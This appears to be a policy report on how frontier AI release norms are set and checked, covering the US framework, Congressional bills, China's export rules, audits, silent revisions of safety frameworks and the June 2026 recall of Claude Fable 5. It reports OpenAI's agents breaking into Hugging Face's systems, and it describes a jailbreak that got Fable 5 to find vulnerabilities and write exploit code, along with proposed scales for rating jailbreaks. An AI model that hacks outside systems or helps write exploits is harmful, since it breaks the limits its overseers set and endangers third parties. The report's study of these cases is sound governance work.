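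The case against treating the framework as mandatory begins with the order, which explicitly disclaims licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way, because the order relies on no law that would authorise one, and that courts would soon have blocked it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that when news outlets said OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary. The framework covers only the strongest closed models, so most developers can release their models without speaking to an official.

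Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. Just Security suggests that a close partnership with the government benefits the largest developers by making them look responsible and helping to keep out competitors. On this view, they joined more for the chance to help write the rules than out of fear of punishment.

The critics describe the events of June and July better. A requirement can be binding without a statute if a company reasonably expects to suffer for ignoring it, and OpenAI accepted a restriction it said it did not want. The government had supplied the penalty that was missing from the prisoner's dilemma. But these events involved two companies over a few weeks, so they are weaker evidence of a permanent system. The government had not finished its framework when it made the request, and it let OpenAI release the model within two weeks.

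An informal system also lacks the published criteria, decision deadlines and appeals that usually come with a real licence. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell which safeguard would satisfy the government, so the threat of a penalty encourages it to stay on good terms with officials more than to adopt any particular safeguard. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use such a system to give his own party early access to a model before an election, or to hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. It does not claim that either has happened.

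The practice could become more binding even without further government threats. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, observes that once most of an industry joins a voluntary programme, people start to treat it as the normal standard of care. Customers, insurers or courts may then ask a company that stayed out why it did not take the same precautions as its peers.

### Three bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a published law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

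| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

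The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require permission for every release of an advanced model. It is the most direct solution to the prisoner's dilemma, because no developer could gain by releasing before the others had finished their tests. It would also make the regulator responsible for every delay. If the regulator had too few experts, models would wait for approval while foreign developers caught up.

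Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a dangerous model but would not have to approve the rest. This is quicker for developers, but officials would have to notice the danger in time, which may be impossible if a company publishes the weights. The bill would also move oversight away from the NSA. Trahan says AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

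The SAFE AI Act relies partly on liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its model does. Its advantage over a fixed fine, such as New York's $1 million, is that the penalty grows with the damage. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Most of the draft's measures would also start 18 months after it passed. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by about three months, they could match a model released the day the law passed with about 15 months left before those measures began.

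The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary government power to restrict a model if the law also required the government to disclose any use of that power, allowed the company to challenge a restriction in court, and perhaps allowed Congress to overrule it. These protections would address much of the criticism of the informal system while still letting the government act in an emergency.

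None of the three proposals is law, and the federal government has spent much of its effort on limiting state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. A bill to suspend conflicting state laws for three years then stalled in the House of Representatives, according to a post by the company Enterprise DNA. Until Congress acts, the duty to publish a framework depends on state law, and government testing depends on an order that the next president could revoke on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.

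### China's release and export controls

China regulated chatbots without waiting for a voluntary practice to develop. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

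The system shows that a government can require approval before release and still have a competitive AI industry. But it was built mostly to control what chatbots tell the Chinese public, including about politics, and a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass. It also applies only to services offered to people in mainland China, so it does not cover a company that only publishes weights for people abroad to download.

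On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, app or API. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

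Rivalry with the United States seems to have done more to produce these controls than any agreement among Chinese developers about safety. The effect on open-weight models will depend on how officials use the simpler licence. They could approve every release as a formality, or first ask for evidence about the model's hacking and biology risks. Asking for evidence would let them act before the weights were public, a power that no Western government has over Chinese developers.

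### What national rules can do about foreign open-weight models

European law has the widest reach on paper. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and its exemptions for open-source models exclude those with systemic risk. A Chinese company that published a model in Europe large enough to count as a systemic risk would therefore have the same duties as Google. Regulators would find it harder to collect a fine if the company had no office, assets or paying customers in Europe. They could order the model's removal from European services, but they could not delete copies that people already had.

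American rules are narrower. The revenue thresholds in California and New York could leave out a foreign start-up with an excellent model and few sales. The federal framework excludes open models, and Axios reports that it expressly avoids restricting them after release. This gives American developers an incentive to publish the weights of a dangerous model instead of hosting it, because they could then avoid the government's review.

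Foreign models also change the payoffs for domestic developers. Suppose two American companies both adopt a safeguard because of a penalty, and customers respond by moving to a Chinese model without it. The penalty may still make both companies comply, but each now gets less than 4. If the payoff falls below 2, both would be better off with no rule and have good reason to lobby for its repeal. Sacks made a similar complaint, writing "This is how you lose the AI race" about the American approach after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July.

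That argument is strongest for safeguards that customers notice, such as long delays or frequent refusals. It is weak for publishing a framework, because publishing one gives customers no reason to switch to another model.

Governments have more control over the businesses between a foreign developer and its users than over the developer itself. They can require cloud companies to test an open-weight model before hosting it, order download sites to remove versions built for crime, and set conditions on what hospitals or public agencies may run. These measures work better for very large models such as Kimi K3, because a regulator can fine the companies that host them. The measures do little about a model that fits on a laptop or an attacker who rents servers in another country.

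Other governments would need China's agreement to influence the developer before it publishes anything. American AI executives discussed a global forum for AI standards with Trump at the G7 summit in June, according to Axios, but China is not a member of the G7. A shared test for the most dangerous capabilities might be easier to agree on than a common licence, because each government could apply it through its own laws. China could use its export licences and the EU its AI Act, but the United States would first have to include open models in its framework.

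## Checking whether the norm is kept

A penalty deters a developer only if someone is likely to notice the breach. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to find out whether its staff ran the tests they promised, or what they did when a model failed one, because this happens inside the company.

### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
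|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What a company promised and how the promise has changed | Whether anyone inside acts on it |
| Outside testing | What a model does under the testers' conditions | Later versions, internal use, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Audits | Whether the company's records match its promises | Events that nobody recorded, and promises too vague to break |
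| Incident reports | Failures that no test predicted | Incidents that nobody noticed or that fall below the reporting threshold |
| Whistleblowers | Decisions that managers kept out of the records | Anything the person did not see, and how common the problem is |

Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to examine a closed model before release, so a company that dislikes their findings can decline to invite them back. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without permission.

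An auditor can go further than a tester and ask for test logs or the minutes of a release decision. METR came close to this when it saw Anthropic's unredacted figures on the acceleration of AI research.

Audits can fail when the auditor depends on the company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee the safety analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of that analysis. The agency's managers also overruled their own engineers' concerns. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

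Aviation also has good models for incident reporting. Pilots can report mistakes anonymously and without blame to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of both the regulator and the industry. Barkett and colleagues want equivalents of both for AI. A no-fault system should bring in more reports of near misses, though it can't replace penalties for companies that hide serious harm.

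### Promises to the White House

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models, to protect the model weights against theft and to help people recognise AI-generated images. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

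In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only that July. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The worst results were for protecting weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, it can't be higher than 21%.)

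A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and too much detail could help thieves. But at least one company disclosed something on each of the security indicators, so the others could probably say more. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since some might have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of compliance and require companies to report their progress, perhaps after six months.

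### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Showing whether companies are becoming more open takes repeated studies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers in three editions, using 100 indicators that cover how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three.

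| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own search for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Companies could publish new information in the reports they submitted, and did so for about 17 indicators on average. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and scored Chinese companies for the first time.

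Some companies did become less open, however. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing ranks also avoids part of the problem, because every company in an edition was scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

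The index measures disclosure and, to some extent, effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find. IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it is little help in judging whether IBM's models are safer than other developers' models.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

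The most thorough assessment of frontier safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42, which came third, write its framework.

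The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Even so, a company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing commitment on each criterion, so companies had room to improve using measures a competitor had already adopted. Nearly every company scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Six other companies had promised frameworks in connection with the Seoul summit but still hadn't published one. One of them was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which later released GLM-5.3.

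A newer index relies on expert judgement. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Unlike a checklist, experts can consider the quality of a practice, though other experts may give different grades.

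### How a score can reward paperwork

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company would earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. It would lose marks for writing "may" instead of "will", whatever it did in practice. Companies also don't always do what they wrote. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

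Companies' rankings depend heavily on what the researchers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The White House study had a similar weakness. Four of its 30 indicators covered labelling AI-generated images and sound, and companies that made neither could get all four points by default. Those points are worth 13%, as much as Apple's entire score. All sixteen companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had all joined the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

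A better method would leave out indicators that don't apply to a company and check some of its promises directly. For example, an auditor could choose five promised tests at random and ask for the dated results, which a company that had only improved its wording would not have.

### Changes that companies don't mention

A score also goes out of date when a company rewrites its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced the following February. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how easily readers could follow such changes by comparing successive versions of the frameworks with the companies' own explanations of what they changed.

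Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven companies. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, Zhu found 392 changes that affected the companies' commitments. Readers could not have identified 64% of these changes from the explanations. For about half of that 64%, the company mentioned the general subject but not the particular change or its direction. It did not mention the rest, 30% of all the changes, at all.

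Google once described a danger level for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version only gave OpenAI the option of using outside evaluators, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

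When companies altered an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework in 75% of cases. But they also added 173 commitments, and the additions and strengthenings together slightly outnumbered the weakenings. The study is therefore better evidence that companies tend to loosen existing promises than that their frameworks became weaker overall. When companies explained their changes, they did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that they were hiding anything, since the people who write these explanations may be keener to describe what is new.

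Zhu was the only human to code the changes. Versions of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass and did the reliability checks, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the 30% figure.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would solve most of the problem with little effort. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, in February 2026, which dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening such promises, but readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 changes from that explanation. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it tightens or loosens the policy.

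### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 turned many of these voluntary documents into legal obligations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the idea behind the law is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and then have public bodies verify what the companies say.

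A year after the law passed, verification was still underdeveloped. The Carnegie report recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats basic matters as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Government and AI companies both want people with the necessary expertise. After working on the report, one contributor joined the California office that receives incident reports, another went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI.

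The law limits what outsiders can learn. It sets no standards for the content of the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers also have to assess the risks of models they use internally. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that large developers send summaries of these assessments to a state agency, normally every three months. A later California Assembly analysis (2025) says that the summaries are confidential, so the public has to trust officials to notice a problem.

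California's SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false statements about their compliance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to detect such statements. It relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Yet *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who the whistleblower protections cover.

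The law's incident reporting rules also did not cover the most prominent AI incident of the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his tougher bill, SB 1047, instead.

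The law requires companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but this doesn't seem to have made the changes easier to follow. Zhu found that companies left 60% of changes unidentified in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. The share of altered commitments that companies weakened fell slightly, from 78% to 72%, even though the risk of fines for breaking commitments might lead companies to make fewer of them. Both comparisons cover too few revisions to show what effect the law had.

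Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the new rules, with a list of the changes in each of four versions. But it has removed the first three versions from its website, so readers can't check Anthropic's list against the earlier texts.

### Normalization of deviance

A company can also drift away from a norm without deciding to break it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and called it the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they gradually treat the departure as normal.

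On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would cause the O-rings sealing the booster joints to fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had openly recorded O-ring damage on earlier flights, but each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable.

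Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such failures and argue that all of them are present in AI development. One is production pressure. NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times, and engineers who wanted to wait had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. AI companies face pressure from one another and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think people who urge caution at these companies now face the same reversed burden of proof.

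Past success can also give false assurance. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). AI developers may make a similar mistake when they release a model without a disaster and conclude that the model and their tests were good enough. The next model may be able to do things the last one could not, so a safe release is even weaker evidence about the next release than a safe shuttle flight was about the next flight.

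Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps important information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. Each specialist sees only part of the problem, and reports lose detail as they pass up the hierarchy. In an AI company, the safety team may record a worrying test result while the people who decide on the release work to a different schedule and hear only a summary.

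The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. AI companies mostly write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results. Outsiders find it hard to challenge these companies because much of the necessary expertise comes from building frontier models.

Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy. They chose Challenger, the 737 MAX and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. They did not study organisations that had similar pressures but avoided an accident, so nobody can tell from their cases how often these conditions lead to disaster. They also acknowledge that engineers can inspect an O-ring more easily than a model's behaviour, and that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were.

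A company may also loosen its rules because it has learned from experience, as Anthropic said when it lengthened the interval between its assessments. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether such changes follow new evidence about safety, which would point to learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release, which would point to deviance becoming normal. Zhu has shown which way commitments tend to move, but nobody has yet compared the timing of those changes with such events.

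### What departing staff can prove

Former employees can describe some of what the documents leave out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

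By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

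Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast. His resignation is good evidence that he believed it, but not that Anthropic had broken a particular promise. Robinson's complaint is more relevant to compliance, because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI reported on safety. But an auditor can't test whether a culture is broken, and could much more easily check a claim that managers had removed a certain result from a certain report. OpenAI's reply was as general as Robinson's complaint.

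People who resign in protest are also not a representative sample of a company's staff. Satisfied colleagues usually stay and say little in public, while some worried ones may keep quiet to protect their jobs. Several people who left OpenAI in 2024 made public accusations too, and Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing such accounts with one another and with the dates of policy changes. If the accounts agreed, the case would be stronger, though less so if the later critics had read the earlier ones.

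Bengio's advice could make checking harder if many people followed it. People who leave a company can speak more freely, and the company may have to change if it loses enough of them. But they can no longer see new test results or object before a release, and their replacements may be less willing to object. Outside auditors with access to internal records would make the public less dependent on former employees or their replacements.

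### Signs that a norm is weakening

Each warning sign in the table has a possible harmless explanation, which an outside checker should try to rule out.

| Warning sign | Case | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A precise figure disappears from a rule | Google removed "2x" from its level for AI research | The figure measured the wrong thing |
| A company announces what it adds but not what it loosens | OpenAI's list of changes left out its weaker commitment on outside access | The company explained the change elsewhere |
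| Outsiders lose information they used to have | Anthropic withdrew old versions of its compliance framework, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute | Publication created a security risk |
| A product appears without a promised document | xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations | The document was only briefly late |
| People who want to wait have to prove the danger | Morton Thiokol's engineers could not stop the Challenger launch | Strong evidence of safety already existed |
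| A serious incident falls below the reporting threshold | California did not count the Hugging Face break-in | Officials got the same information another way |
| An overseer relies on the company's own staff | Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX | Independent experts repeated enough of the work |
| People responsible for safety reports resign in protest | David Robinson left OpenAI | Records and other witnesses contradict the complaint |

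## Changing or withdrawing a system people already use

Switching off a faulty hosted model is technically easy, but deciding whether the fault justifies the disruption is hard. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to settle that question in public, with no agreed way to do so.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would usually not reach anything dangerous.

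Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Several technology companies raised security concerns with the White House. A message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had the most influence, according to people quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

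At 1:15 pm on 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The company asked what the problem was. At 5:21 pm it received an export control order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order required Anthropic to have a licence to supply either model to another country or to anyone who was not a US citizen, including US permanent residents and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

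The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days before it went offline, and it returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks.

### The administration's case

Officials feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). David Sacks, the former AI czar, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it, and that "Dario refused." Someone briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

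There was a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. When someone first reports a bypass, nobody can be sure how far it extends. Withdrawing a hosted model is also reversible if the alarm proves false, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

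The order was poorly suited to this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian security engineer living in Seattle lost access. In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but gave no details of the security concern. His department had tested Fable before its release and found no significant problems, and people familiar with the decision said the NSA took no part in it.

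The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude. In February, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Other officials were looking for a way to end the dispute, so it is hard to judge how much it influenced the order. A procedure with published criteria would have made that influence easier to rule out.

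### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic defended itself mainly by showing that other models could do the same things. It tested several weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. On this evidence, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

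Anthropic is an interested party. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public that month, after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion. It also chose the models and ran the tests. But others supported its main point. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, said she had read the research and that it did not describe a jailbreak. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as nothing new.

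CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested Fable's safeguards before and after the changes. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the original safeguards, which the department had treated as an emergency. In his public statement, Lutnick said only that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the administration denies that it approves releases.

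The comparison shows that weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities Amazon happened to find, but the same jailbreak might also have worked on harder ones. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. An outside tester could check this by using it on vulnerabilities that Mythos can find and weaker models cannot. The case for a recall is poor if the jailbroken Fable fails to find them, but if it succeeds, the earlier comparison is irrelevant.

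Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. Later tests support this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the cost to an attacker of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable's return, so they can't show for certain how strong its safeguards were on 12 June. But a government that recalled every model with a known jailbreak would have had to recall Grok and Gemini first.

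A recall standard therefore has to be based on what the jailbreak lets people do that they could not do with the models left on the market. Anthropic's remedy, for example, was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus answers, the user may get much the same help, so the classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to stop attackers.

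### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

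An assessor scores a jailbreak on four things. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models. Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A confidential finding that took specialists months scores zero on discoverability.

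The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak informational, no matter how broad or easy it is. The table applies this method to the Fable case and to an invented one, in which someone posts a prompt online that gets a model to write working attacks on many kinds of power-grid software. Both the scores and the scale are illustrative. Each part gets 0 to 4 points, and a total of 1–4 is low, 5–8 is medium, 9–12 is high and 13–16 is critical.

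| Case | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, accepting Anthropic's comparison | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Informational |
| Fable, assuming a small gain over other models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6, medium |
| Invented attack on power grids | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15, critical |

The Fable case moves from informational to medium if the capability gain rises by one point, so the rating depends heavily on who runs the comparison and which models they choose. Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that greatly helped experts (4) but was narrow (1), hard to use (1) and secret (0) would also total 6, though it could do far more damage in the hands of a hostile government. Anthropic's draft allows for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which assessors may raise when, for example, a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical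 flaw in widely used software.

A jailbreak's severity rating also needs a date, because the severity can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner looks for Log4Shell. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated critical, while a simple database attack found in common tutorials is rated informational.

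The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed its own four measures a few days earlier. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) also covers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could reproduce it. Its fourth measure, depth, is whether the technique works for only a single reply or for a long task the model carries out by itself. This is a useful addition because a real break-in usually takes many steps.

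Anthropic's scale is still a draft, but the idea has spread. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate software flaws. The Forum's version is also a proposal, and no government has said it will base a recall on either scale.

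### What a recall costs

Security teams lost Mythos 5 as well as Fable, although Amazon's report concerned only Fable. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers had equivalent tools (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, a large part of a lead over attackers that may last only a few months. More than a hundred executives and security specialists, from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of them were customers who stood to lose from the ban, although Google sells a competing model.

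Businesses also lose work they have built around a model. Fable had been out for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it, and those that did could go back to Opus 4.8. The episode is therefore little guide to how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that thousands of companies have used for a year. The ban on foreign nationals would have caused further trouble if it had lasted, because security companies employ many of them. Gloster warned that such a broad restriction could split teams, slow patching and push people towards workarounds that nobody monitors.

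The recall may also discourage developers from cooperating with the government. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release, but this did not prevent the recall. An unnamed lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why another developer would volunteer for testing after that.

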